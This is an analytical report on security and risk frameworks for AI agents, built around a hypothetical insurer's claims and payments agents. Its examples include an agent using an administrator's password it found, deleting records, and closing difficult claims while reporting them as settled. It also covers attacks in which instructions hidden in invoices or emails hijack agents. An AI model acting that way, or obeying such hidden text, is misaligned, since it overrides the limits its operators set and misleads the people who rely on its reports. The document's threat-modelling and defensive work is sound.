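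ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, shares a clause structure with ISO 27001, so a company can avoid some duplication by running one management system for both and combining the audits. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society. An insurer could use that assessment to consider the effect on a policyholder whose claim an AI agent refused because of her address. ISO/IEC 27090 focuses more on security and offers guidance on threats to AI systems. It contains no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it.

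The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, has already extended its own list of controls to agents in a guide written with two security vendors, Astrix and Cequence. In *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*, an announcement on Zawya, the three organisations promise to help security teams protect agents "without adopting a new framework". They also describe risks that traditional controls "were never built to address". Both statements can be true, but the announcement gives no evidence that organisations using the guide have fewer incidents.

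| Document | What it extends | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST single-agent and multi-agent overlays | SP 800-53 | Proposed; neither published as of 2 December 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Preliminary draft released December 2025 |
| NIST agent identity project | OAuth 2.0 and other identity standards | Design principles published 27 October 2026; practice guide planned |
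| Berkeley agentic profile | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published February 2026; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Shares its structure with ISO 27001 | Published December 2023; certification available |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security guidance for AI systems | Draft international standard in 2025 |
| CIS guide for agents | CIS Controls | Published April 2026 |

### Do extensions arrive too late?

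Companies were already deploying agents while NIST was still discussing its overlays, and a control issued two years after the system it governs is of little use. Supporters of extension can reply that the parent controls are already in force. AC-6, for example, applied to the claims agent's account from the day the insurer created it. NIST also says organisations can write their own overlays, so the insurer does not have to wait for an official one.

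A separate framework would not necessarily arrive sooner than an extension, because both have to pass through committees. For example, the European committees working on the AI Act have been drafting a cybersecurity standard specifically for AI. Nannini and colleagues report that the main lists of agent threats appeared after the standard's drafting cycle, and that the working documents did not yet reflect them.

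Delay, however, makes vendors harder to compare. If every company writes its own version of AC-6, two vendors might both say they apply least privilege to their agents, though one restricts access to a single claim and the other to the whole claims department. A shared overlay would settle such differences, but until NIST publishes one, customers will have to read each vendor's version.

### Do extensions inherit the wrong assumptions?

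The more serious objection is that an overlay starts from controls written for people and predictable software, and may keep the assumptions behind them. NIST warns in its report on a 2026 workshop, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, that incident-response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, says the detection controls in existing incident frameworks do not adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. An organisation that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may then shut down far more than it needs to. The insurer, for example, might suspend all its claims because it could not identify the ones its agent had mishandled.

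NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its existing guide to incident response, and MeriTalk describes a possible division into two parts. One would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The £12,000 payment would belong in the second part, as a malfunction, because no attacker was involved.

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that deploy agents can use it too. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework and SP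 800-61 but adds a new kind of event, the "SI control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source.

The definition depends on whether anyone told the agent to do what it did. If the claims agent sends out bank details because of a hidden instruction in an email, the agencies count the action as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker, so the leak is an ordinary security incident. If the agent finds an administrator's password while trying to clear a backlog and uses it unprompted, that could be a control incident. The distinction is useful because the insurer would respond to the leak by looking for the attacker, and to the use of the password by restricting or withdrawing the agent.

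Investigators may struggle to apply it, though, because they would have to establish that no hostile text influenced the agent, and the insurer's logs may not contain everything the agent read. The practices also offer less to victims. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that they leave victims dangerously exposed. If another company's agent entered an insurer's network, the insurer would mostly have to rely on its existing incident plan.

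These revisions show that an extension can replace an inherited assumption once somebody has identified it. An overlay could do the same for separation of duties by requiring the payments agent to use a different model from the claims agent and to read the original invoice.

Extending a catalogue beyond its purpose is much harder. NIST says its overlays will focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, so they would not cover the refused burst-pipe claim, and neither does ISO 27001. To cover that risk, the insurer would have to combine its security framework with something like ISO/IEC 42001 and put one person in charge of both.

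Extending a framework also depends on knowing which controls need to change. A security team working through SP 800-53 will use AC-6, the least-privilege control, to check what the claims agent can open, but may never consider that a plumber's invoice could contain instructions the agent might follow.

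## The case for a separate list of agent threats

One argument for a separate list is that general headings can hide the ways agents fail, and organisations rarely assign an owner, a test or a budget to a failure they have never named.

Suppose the insurer's register had no entry for hidden instructions, only the general heading "unauthorised disclosure of customer data". The head of information security would own that heading and would probably spend the money on encrypting laptops and training clerks, because those measures address the leaks the company has already had. The firm that tests the insurer's security each year would take its scope from the register, so it would attack the mailbox and the database but never send the claims agent an invoice containing hidden instructions. The head of claims, who decided to use the agent, would own none of the risk. All three would be doing their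 jobs properly, but an entry called "agent obeys instructions in a document" would give them a specific risk to own, test and budget for.

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe a similar problem in software testing. An ordinary scanner that finds a system command in an agent's code will correctly warn that an attacker might tamper with it, but it won't reveal the larger danger that a language model writes the command after reading text from strangers. Leath and Huang scanned a sample agent with a tool that traces such chains, and several findings that reviewers would normally rate as medium or informational turned out to have serious consequences. They wrote the article to present the tool and don't report how many of these problems a careful reviewer would have found without it.

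### McKinsey's five risk drivers

In October 2025, McKinsey, which sells consulting on this kind of project, argued to executives that companies should revise their risk taxonomies. It compared agents to employees, calling them "digital insiders" that have access and can cause harm by mistake or because an attacker has compromised them. It said a revised taxonomy should include five "risk drivers".

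Chained vulnerabilities are flaws in one agent that spread to others, as when a misclassified debt leads to a bad loan. Data corruption propagation is similar but starts with poor data. In McKinsey's example, an agent mislabels a batch of clinical trial results, and other agents then use them to analyse the drug's efficacy and report to regulators. Synthetic-identity risk arises when attackers forge an agent's identity, and untraceable data leakage occurs when agents exchange data without leaving a record. In cross-agent task escalation, a malicious agent exploits another agent's trust. For example, a compromised hospital scheduling agent gets patient records from a clinical-data agent by falsely claiming that a doctor requested them, without setting off an alert.

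In the hospital example, the hospital would probably review who has access to patient records under "unauthorised disclosure", and the clinical-data agent would pass because reading records is its job. Under the more specific heading "cross-agent task escalation", the hospital would have to ask how that agent confirms that a doctor made the request.

But the five drivers overlap, and they leave out the insurer's most obvious problem. Chained vulnerabilities and data corruption propagation differ mainly in whether the error starts in faulty logic or faulty data, and an investigator may not be able to tell which. Four of the five arise when agents interact, which was still uncommon among the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted. An insurer that copied the drivers into its taxonomy would still have no heading for the fraudulent repair invoice, because none of the five covers an instruction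 hidden in an outside document. McKinsey does recommend guardrails against adversarial prompts elsewhere in the article.

McKinsey's main remedies are an inventory of agents, logs of what they exchange, access management, guardrails and isolated environments. The insurer's frameworks already include most of these, but a new heading can still help if it gets someone to apply them to the agent.

### OWASP's ten entries

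OWASP, the security community whose threat taxonomy the six agencies recommend, released a more detailed list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, on 10 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The definitions below condense those in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), slides by one of the project's leaders. The examples apply the definitions to the insurer.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example at the insurer |
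|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Text that the agent reads changes its objective | An invoice tells the claims agent to email out bank details |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Told to clear out old records, the agent deletes open claims |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or borrows more authority than it should have | The payments agent's access key ends up in the claims agent's notes, and the claims agent uses it |
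| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt or agent introduces harmful behaviour | The mailbox connector returns text that suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | An attachment persuades the agent to run a script |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts later decisions | A letter leads the agent to note that one repair firm needs no checks |
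| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | A forged message from the "claims agent" requests a payment |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault or attack spreads through connected agents | A misread £1,200 invoice becomes a £12,000 payment |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent's account | A clerk approves a new bank account because the agent reports that it has verified it |
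| 10. Rogue agents | A misaligned or compromised agent pursues ends of its own | The agent closes difficult claims to shorten its queue and reports them as settled |

The list is most useful for identifying the separate weaknesses behind an attack, whereas "unauthorised disclosure" describes only the result. The leak of bank details involves the first three entries. A hidden instruction changed the agent's goal, the agent used its ordinary email tool to send the data, and its account could open every customer's record. For the first, Sotiropoulos recommends screening what the agent reads; for the second, limiting its tools and requiring approval for individual actions; and for the third, issuing credentials that work only for the current workflow.

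For the same reason, the entries make poor categories for a risk register. A single leak would belong under three of them, so a board report that added up risks by entry might count it three times, or only under the entry its author chose. The insurer could keep its existing category and add a field for the OWASP entries involved. Senior managers would still see the company's total exposure to data disclosure, and the security team could pull up every risk that involves goal hijack. Each risk would also keep one owner, avoiding the divided responsibility that worries supporters of a single framework.

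### What the ranking can tell a risk officer

OWASP says the list followed more than a year of research and drew on over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. An expert review board evaluated it, with members from bodies including NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos names JPMorgan, Airbus and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority among the organisations consulted. Some contributors also sell agent security. One vendor, HUMAN, used its endorsement in OWASP's announcement to promote its own product.

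*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* names an incident for most of its entries, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say they designed to respond to real failures. The incidents show that these failures can happen, but the list gives no frequencies, so the head of claims can't turn a position in the ranking into a likelihood score. For example, goal hijack ranks first and cascading failures eighth, but an insurer can't infer from this that goal hijack is more common.

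The insurer's own system is a better guide than the threats' ranking. Anyone can email the claims agent, so goal hijack deserves its high likelihood rating in the register. If the agent has no tool for running code, unexpected code execution is close to impossible. Insecure communication between agents might matter more than either if the payments agent accepts any message that carries the claims agent's name.

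The list gives a risk officer ten threats to ask the agent's builders about, and a reason to be suspicious if nobody has tested for one of them. It also gives buyers and vendors common terms, so the insurer can ask a vendor how its agent handles memory poisoning and compare the answer with a competitor's.

OWASP has since produced better evidence for a related list, which covers applications built on language models in general. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on research into thousands of real incidents. In it, "excessive agency", or giving a model more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury, who sits on the agent list's review board and runs technology at the security vendor Zenity, said expert judgement and the incident record matched most clearly on this risk. That supports the concern about agents' permissions, but no one has published the same check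 for the ten agent entries.

The data needed to estimate the likelihood of agent threats may be accumulating. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries, links each incident to the agent list. Counting the incidents would still not produce a likelihood, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. Disclosed cases probably also over-represent attacks that interest security researchers. An insurer that overpaid a plumber by £10,800, for example, would be more likely to correct its accounts than to report an AI security incident.

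### MAESTRO and the layers of an agent

A list of threats doesn't show the insurer where in its system to look for them. Security teams work that out through threat modelling, in which they go through a system's design and ask how each part could fail or be attacked. In STRIDE, a common method developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, an analyst draws the system's components and asks about six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering, denying having taken an action, disclosing information, blocking a service and gaining extra privileges.

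Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* explains why agents fit badly into a STRIDE diagram. STRIDE treats processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors as different things, and an agent can be all of them. Leath and Huang add that conventional systems have fairly fixed trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted component to a more trusted one. An agent decides at runtime which boundaries to cross, so the analyst cannot draw its path in advance.

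Huang (2025) proposed an alternative, MAESTRO, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in February 2025. MAESTRO divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers, and the analyst looks for threats within each layer, then between layers. The examples below come from Huang, except prompt injection, which Leath and Huang assign to the first layer.

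| Layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Prompt injection |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document stores | An attacker steals data from the store |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software used to build the agent | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An attacker moves from one compromised system to others |
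| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Logs expose sensitive information |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers, including security agents | An attacker corrupts a security agent's data so that it misses threats |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Business applications, users and other agents | One agent impersonates another |

Using the fifth layer, the insurer would probably identify a risk that its other documents omit. The claims agent's prompts contain policyholders' emails and bank details, so the fuller logs that McKinsey recommends would create a second store of the data the insurer is trying to protect.

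Examining the connections between layers also shows how gaps combine. Leath and Huang's sample agent had four gaps that each looked minor but together gave a stranger a route to the company's data. Text from a user reached the model, the model's output went straight to the software that calls tools, and nothing checked that output before the tools ran commands or queried the database. The agent also saved its conversations, so one successful injection could affect later ones.

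The layers are not precisely defined. Leath and Huang place the tools' ability to act in layer 3 in one passage and in layer 4 in another, so two analysts could easily assign the same threat to different layers. Their tool analyses code in depth only for the first three layers, so the insurer has to examine its servers, its logs and the traffic between its agents by other means. The tool can also create a lot of work. It produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. Leath and Huang say that most teams they have worked with read about MAESTRO, agreed with it and went back to their old scanners.

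### A standard for certification and a standard for enforcement

Neither OWASP's list nor MAESTRO provides proof that the insurer can demand from a vendor. AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents, is meant to fill that gap by letting vendors have their agents certified. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also sells insurance for agents. The standard's requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. That range is wider than ISO 27001's, and a reliability requirement could apply to the misread invoice.

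A standard written for agents can have gaps too. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) compares the AIUC-1 standard with the ten agent threats and finds eight priority areas where it may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity, containment of running agents, and checks on where components came from. These areas are central to the insurer's problems, and existing frameworks already cover identity and suppliers in some detail. A vendor that replaced ISO 27001 with AIUC-1 might therefore gain reliability tests but lose some coverage of access.

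OWASP has also moved from naming threats towards stopping them. In September 2026 it announced it had taken on a donated specification for controlling agents as they work. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the specification defines how agent platforms should provide hooks, points where separate software can inspect an action and apply a policy before the action goes ahead. A company could write one rule and use it on agents from different suppliers.

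For the insurer, such a rule might hold any payment to a bank account that the plumber has not used before. The rule would work even if the hidden instruction had fooled the claims agent, because the model does not enforce it. Somebody still has to think of the rule, and the hook cannot check whether the plumber really has changed banks. The hold is much like the two-person approval that an overlay could require under AC-3(2), and the standard adds a common place to attach the hold.

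### How the lists overlap

The table below matches OWASP's entries with McKinsey's drivers and the six agencies' categories. It compares headings and definitions, so "none" means a list has no heading for the problem, even if the accompanying text mentions it.

| OWASP entry | McKinsey driver | Six-agency category |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | None | Behaviour, in part |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | None | Behaviour, in part |
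| Identity and privilege abuse | Cross-agent task escalation; synthetic identity | Privilege |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | None | Design and configuration, in part |
| Unexpected code execution | None | Design and configuration, in part |
| Memory and context poisoning | Data corruption propagation, in part | None |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Cross-agent task escalation; synthetic identity | Privilege; structural |
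| Cascading failures | Chained vulnerabilities; data corruption propagation | Structural |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | None | Behaviour, in part |
| Rogue agents | None | Behaviour |
| None | Untraceable data leakage | Accountability |

The three lists agree most on misused identities and on failures that spread between agents. Six of OWASP's ten entries, including its first, goal hijack, have no counterpart in McKinsey's list. A company's choice of list therefore affects which risks it finds, at least if it reads only the headings.

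The last row reflects a disagreement about what counts as a risk. McKinsey and the agencies treat the inability to trace an agent's actions as a risk in itself. Sotiropoulos recommends detailed logs as a defence against the ten threats, which makes a missing log a control failure. ORX would probably agree with him, since it wants to keep control failures out of a list of events. But a company that follows OWASP may have no entry for being unable to explain an agent's decision afterwards, and so may not check whether it could.

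The refused burst-pipe claim does not fit properly in any of the three lists. The agencies' accountability category would cover the insurer's difficulty in finding out why the agent refused the claim, but not the unfairness of the refusal. Security specialists wrote or reviewed most of this material, and it mainly covers what they know.

### Duplication and ageing

Because so many lists overlap, companies may repeat the same work. Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely* expects readers to see MAESTRO as "yet another framework", and answers that agents raise problems that earlier methods do not address. Having separate documents is also partly defensible because they do different jobs. *Overview*, a reference guide to MAESTRO, describes it as a complement to OWASP's threat taxonomy. The insurer could use the taxonomy to decide what to look for and MAESTRO to decide where to look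 for it.

Crosswalks, tables that link the entries in one document to those in another, are a more practical answer. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. A security team that has identified a threat can look up which of its existing controls address it and where it has none. The insurer could use a second list without needing a second set of auditors or procedures.

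A crosswalk can show that a control is relevant to a threat without showing that it is adequate. Suppose it linked goal hijack to a requirement that systems validate their input. The insurer's claim form already rejects letters in the amount field and dates in the future, so the team might mark the threat as covered. But an invoice containing the sentence "the manager has approved this account" would pass these checks, because the sentence is ordinary text. The team would still have to test the agent with malicious invoices to find out whether the control works.

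Crosswalks also don't keep lists up to date, and they need revision whenever a document on either side changes. In 2026, OWASP replaced the 2025 edition of its language-model list with one that had a different order and broader coverage. Names can vary too. OWASP called the first threat on its agent list "agent behavior hijacking" in the announcement but "agent goal hijack" in the published entry. A register that refers to threats by name or rank should therefore record which edition it used.

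The agent list has lasted better than the objection implies. In late November 2026, nearly a year after the list's release, OWASP listed no later edition and was still using the original ten entries to classify third-quarter incidents. The entries are broad enough to cover new attacks. For example, a hidden instruction is a goal hijack whether it arrives in an email, a calendar invitation or a future product.

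An assessment of a particular agent goes out of date much sooner. Leath and Huang found that threat models were often thorough at first but fell behind as developers added tools, changed instructions or connected a new memory system. They recommend checking every change to the code and reporting only the threats it introduces. An insurer could do this for an agent it builds itself, but not for one it rents from a vendor whose code it cannot see.

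Reassessment also takes a lot of work if every agent has to be checked against the whole list. An insurer with forty agents would have four hundred combinations of agent and threat to consider. Many of the threats would be irrelevant to an agent that only summarises internal documents and cannot send or delete anything or make payments.

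## The case for starting from what an agent can do

Much of that work goes into ruling out threats that a particular agent could never pose. The insurer could avoid some of it by first asking what each agent can do, then using the answer to decide which risks to assess and how strict its controls should be. Khoo and colleagues turned this idea into the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which a central governance team can apply to every agent in an organisation.

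### Why classify by action

Classifying agents by their actions lasts longer than classifying them by their tools, because developers often replace a tool without changing what the agent does with it. Several competing services let an agent search the web, for example, and a control written for one goes out of date when developers switch to another. If the insurer moved its claims mailbox to a new email provider, the claims agent would need a new connector, but it would still read mail from strangers and could still meet a hidden instruction there.

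A single tool can also permit very different actions. GitHub, a service where programmers store code, offers a connector that lets an agent read other people's proposed changes and add its own code. A company that approved "the GitHub connector" would approve both, perhaps without noticing. Khoo and colleagues conclude that controls written tool by tool would become obsolete, inconsistent and too restrictive.

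Actions are also easier for non-specialists to understand. The head of claims may not know what insecure inter-agent communication is, but can say whether the agent sends letters that no clerk has read. Khoo and colleagues consider this vital because someone who knows the business has to judge how much each failure would matter.

The hardest case for this approach is an agent that operates a computer through a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that such an agent can take any action a human can take with a computer and browser. ARC counts computer use as one capability among thirteen. But an agent logged in to the insurer's bank can also make payments, and one logged in to the company's email can also write to customers. A team that ticked only "computer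 use" would miss both capabilities, so it has to go through the agent's accounts and tick every capability they permit.

### How ARC builds a list of risks

ARC covers risks from an agentic system's components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory that every agent has. The design covers how agents connect to one another, what roles and access each one has, and how the organisation monitors them and traces their decisions. The capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own. GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, the project's website, distinguishes baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks that apply only to agents with a particular capability.

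The table below lists the thirteen capabilities. The research and coding agents are hypothetical examples from Khoo and colleagues. The last column applies the list to the insurer's claims agent and payments agent together.

| Capability | What the system can do on its own | Research agent | Coding agent | Insurer's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and goal management | Turn a broad instruction into steps and adjust them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
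| Agent delegation | Assign tasks to other agents | No | No | Yes |
| Tool use | Choose among several tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural language communication | Converse with people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multimodal understanding and generation | Work with images, audio or video | No | No | No |
| Official communication | Send messages that formally represent the organisation | No | No | Yes |
| Business transactions | Make payments, bookings or other commitments | No | No | Yes |
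| Internet and search access | Look things up online | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computer use | Operate a screen, mouse and keyboard | No | No | No |
| Other programmatic interfaces | Exchange data with outside systems through their software interfaces | No | No | No |
| Code execution | Write and run code | No | Yes | No |
| File and data management | Read, change and organise files and databases | No | Yes | Yes |
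| System management | Change configurations, computing resources and access settings | No | Yes | No |

The governance team then asks how each component, design feature or capability could fail. ARC lists three failure modes. The first is agent failure, in which the agent performs badly without outside interference, as when the claims agent misreads an invoice. The second is external manipulation, in which someone tricks the agent, for instance with a hidden instruction. The third is a tool or resource malfunction, such as a policy database that returns last year's policy.

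The team also records what harm would follow, using nine hazard categories. Four cover security harms to data, to applications, to infrastructure and networks, and to identity and access management. The other five cover safety: illegal activity, including help with weapons of mass destruction; discriminatory or hateful content, which also covers biased decisions; inappropriate content; danger to users; and misrepresentation (the spread of false information).

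Each register entry combines a source, a failure mode and a hazard. For example, a malicious website that injects a prompt is external manipulation of the internet-access capability, and could lead to any of the nine hazards. A badly built tool that fails to check a user's permissions is a tool malfunction that leads to an access hazard. The four components, three design features and thirteen capabilities make 20 sources, which combine with three failure modes and nine hazards to give 540 possible entries. Many make no sense; for example, instructions cannot malfunction the way a tool can. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, and their draft register has 46. That rule keeps the register short, but it excludes new kinds of failure until someone has demonstrated or suffered them.

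Each risk comes with suggested controls at three levels. Every system must have the cardinal controls (level 0). Teams should adopt the standard controls (level 1) or adapt them meaningfully, and the best-practice controls (level 2) are for high-risk systems. For the risk that a model is not capable enough, the cardinal controls include comparing several models before deployment and logging everything the chosen model reads and writes. Human approval for high-impact actions is a standard control. Reading the model's system card, the document in which its developer describes its tests and limits, is only a best-practice control, which seems too lenient because it takes just an afternoon.

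### The research agent and the coding agent

Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems, a research agent and a coding agent. The research agent takes a question, agrees the scope with the user, searches the web and writes a report. The coding agent builds a simple web app from a plain-language description, shows the user a preview and then puts it on a test server.

| | Research agent | Coding agent |
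|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum scores for action | Impact 3, likelihood 4 | Impact 3, likelihood 3 |
| Risks that meet both minimums | 10 | 25 |
| Controls required | 17 | "Much higher", with no figure given |

The coding agent has more than twice as many risks to treat, which fits the idea that a more capable agent deserves more scrutiny. But its hypothetical owner is also more cautious and uses a lower likelihood threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the agent's capabilities.

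The totals also conflict with the accompanying register. The example gives the coding agent 48 applicable risks, but the register has only 46 entries. The ten risks listed for the research agent include numbers 053 and 054, which are not in the register. An appendix that scores the research agent line by line has 28 rows, nine of which meet both minimums. The totals probably come from an earlier, longer register. Under the published one, the research agent would have 28 applicable risks and the coding agent 37. The coding agent still has more, but a risk team that uses the example for training will be unable to reproduce the stated answers.

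ARC saves work on 28 of its 46 risks, which a team can skip unless its agent has the relevant capability. The other 18 come from components and design, so they apply to every agent. An insurer with forty agents would therefore have at least 720 assessments to make, compared with 400 for OWASP's ten threats, although many of the 18 risks need only one answer for the whole company, such as whether it buys its models from trusted developers.

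### What the minimum scores decide

One risk is that the coding agent overwrites or deletes files or database tables. Khoo and colleagues rate the impact 3, because the agent works only on a test server that no customer uses. They rate the likelihood 4, because other coding tools, including Replit's, have done this, although rarely. Both scores meet the company's minimums, so the team has to act. The team might require human approval for any destructive change and keep earlier versions of files as backups.

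If the company raised its minimum for impact from 3 to 4, the team would no longer have to do either, though the agent would be just as likely to delete a table. The rating of 3 also depends on the test server. If a developer connected the agent to a live customer database, the impact would be far higher, and somebody would have to notice the change and rescore the risk.

Changing a minimum score can have a large effect or none. In the research agent's appendix, raising the minimum likelihood from 4 to 5 would cut the number of relevant risks from nine to four. Lowering it to 3, as the coding agent's cautious owner did, would add none, because no risk in the appendix combines a likelihood of 3 with an impact of 3 or more. A company could therefore adopt a stricter policy without acting on any more risks, and it would find this out only by trying the new minimum on agents it had already scored.

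The appendix also scores one risk twice, apparently by mistake. The inability to audit a failure has an impact score of 1 in one row and 2 in another. Both scores are well below the minimum that requires action, so the discrepancy has no effect here. For a risk near the minimum, a one-point difference would determine whether the team had to act.

### Scoring the claims agent

The insurer's two agents have seven capabilities between them, and 37 risks in the published register apply to them. The table shows six of those risks with invented scores and uses the research agent's minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

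| Risk in ARC's draft register | Source | Impact | Likelihood | Must the insurer act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through a malicious file | File and data management | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Exposure of sensitive data | File and data management | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Errors that spread from one agent to another | Design | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Inability to audit a failure | Design | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Unauthorised payment | Business transactions | 4 | 3 | No |
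| Inaccurate promise to a customer | Official communication | 3 | 3 | No |

The likelihood of an unauthorised payment, in the fifth row, depends partly on the first row. The fraudulent repair invoice reaches the payments agent through the claims agent, and a hidden instruction in a file is rated very likely in the first row. The form doesn't prompt the scorer to consider the two rows together, so someone might reasonably give unauthorised payment a 3 because the payments agent has a spending limit and rarely misbehaves. A scorer who considered both rows would probably give it a 4 or 5, and the insurer would then have to act on it.

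The result also depends on what counts as one system. Khoo and colleagues define capabilities for an agentic system as a whole, so the insurer should put both agents on one form. If different departments run the agents and fill in separate forms, the claims agent's form will show no power to make payments and the payments agent's form will show no outside mail, so both agents will look safer than they are.

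A list of capabilities also leaves out the scope of each one. The claims agent's account could once open every customer's record and can now open only one at a time, but the agent's capabilities are the same. The insurer's most useful control therefore appears only in the impact score, and a manager who saw just the list would think nothing had improved.

ARC covers the refused burst-pipe claim better than the security frameworks do, but only partly. Its hazard categories include biased decisions, yet the draft register has no entry for them, and none of the thirteen capabilities covers judging a person's claim or application. Most of the capabilities concern what an agent does to files, money and other systems. An insurer would have to add "decides claims" as a fourteenth capability and write the risks for it.

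The insurer would still need its existing taxonomy to report to the board. Directors could use a total for "file and data management" to see which kind of agent to worry about, but they also need to know whether the company stands to lose money, data or its customers' trust. ARC's hazard categories are closer to describing those losses. The insurer could use capabilities to decide which risks to consider for each agent, and then file those risks under its existing headings.

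### Choosing the scores, and a wider source of risks

Scorers need criteria for choosing between a 3 and a 4. ARC's general criteria for impact include how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. Its criteria for likelihood include how easily someone could repeat an attack and how much access they would need. IMDA's framework, published in January 2026, is more specific to agents. It lists factors that raise impact or likelihood, all of which apply to the claims agent.

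| IMDA's factor | What it affects | The claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | An error costs a customer or the insurer money |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | It can see bank details |
| Scope of actions | Impact | It can send mail and request payments as well as read records |
| Reversibility | Impact | The insurer cannot recall an email and may not recover a payment |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Incoming mail can carry instructions, and outgoing mail can carry data to strangers |
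| Autonomy | Likelihood | It chooses its own steps |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | A single repair is simple; a leak that damages several flats is not |

Reversibility is the most useful addition. Booking a meeting in the wrong week and paying the wrong account are both small mistakes for an agent to make, but only the booking is easy to undo. The tables contain no numbers, so two people could still weigh the factors differently, but they would be considering the same ones.

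IMDA also separates an agent's action-space (the actions it may take) from its autonomy (how freely it decides when and how to take them). The insurer could leave the claims agent's tools unchanged but make it follow a written procedure for every burst pipe. This would make its behaviour easier to predict without changing its action-space. ARC captures some of this through its planning and tool-use capabilities, which an agent either has or lacks. IMDA treats autonomy as a matter of degree, ranging from a person approving every step to people only observing and perhaps auditing the agent's actions afterwards.

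The difference matters when a person approves what the agent does. ARC defines official communication as publishing directly, without human oversight. If a clerk reads every letter before it goes out, the agent no longer has that capability, and the risks attached to it are removed from the form. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. A clerk who has approved three hundred good letters may stop reading them, and the agent will then have the capability again without anyone having recorded it on the form. IMDA recommends regularly auditing whether human oversight still works.

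*AGENTSAFE*, by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM (2025), proposes a similar method but takes its risks from a much wider source. A team first lists every tool and resource the agent can reach as it plans, acts, observes and reflects. It then matches each capability with entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks sorted by cause and by subject, such as privacy or fairness. Where the repository has nothing suitable, the team adds risks specific to agents. Each risk in the resulting register leads to a machine-readable rule that allows or blocks the agent's actions as it works.

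Their example is a diagnostic agent in a hospital. Because it has access to patient records, it could leak identifiable data, a risk they file under privacy and security. Its ability to explain itself to patients creates another risk, which they call false legibility, where the agent rejects a treatment and gives a simplistic reason that misleads both patient and doctor. This closely resembles the refused burst-pipe claim. Starting from a catalogue that covers fairness and transparency made it easier to see this risk, which ARC's register omits.

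The drawback of the wider source is that nobody can check an agent against 1,600 risks, so the outcome depends on who chooses among them. The hospital example has only one risk for each capability. Its capabilities are also narrower than ARC's. One of them, "integration with insurance APIs", would need rewriting whenever the hospital changed that connection. Khan and colleagues get a more concrete register but lose some of the stability that made capabilities attractive.

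### Harm that needs several capabilities

The unauthorised payment is another combined risk that a register with one line per capability can miss. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge such risks but offer no way to find them. Scoring every combination is impractical, since thirteen capabilities make 78 pairs and 286 triples.

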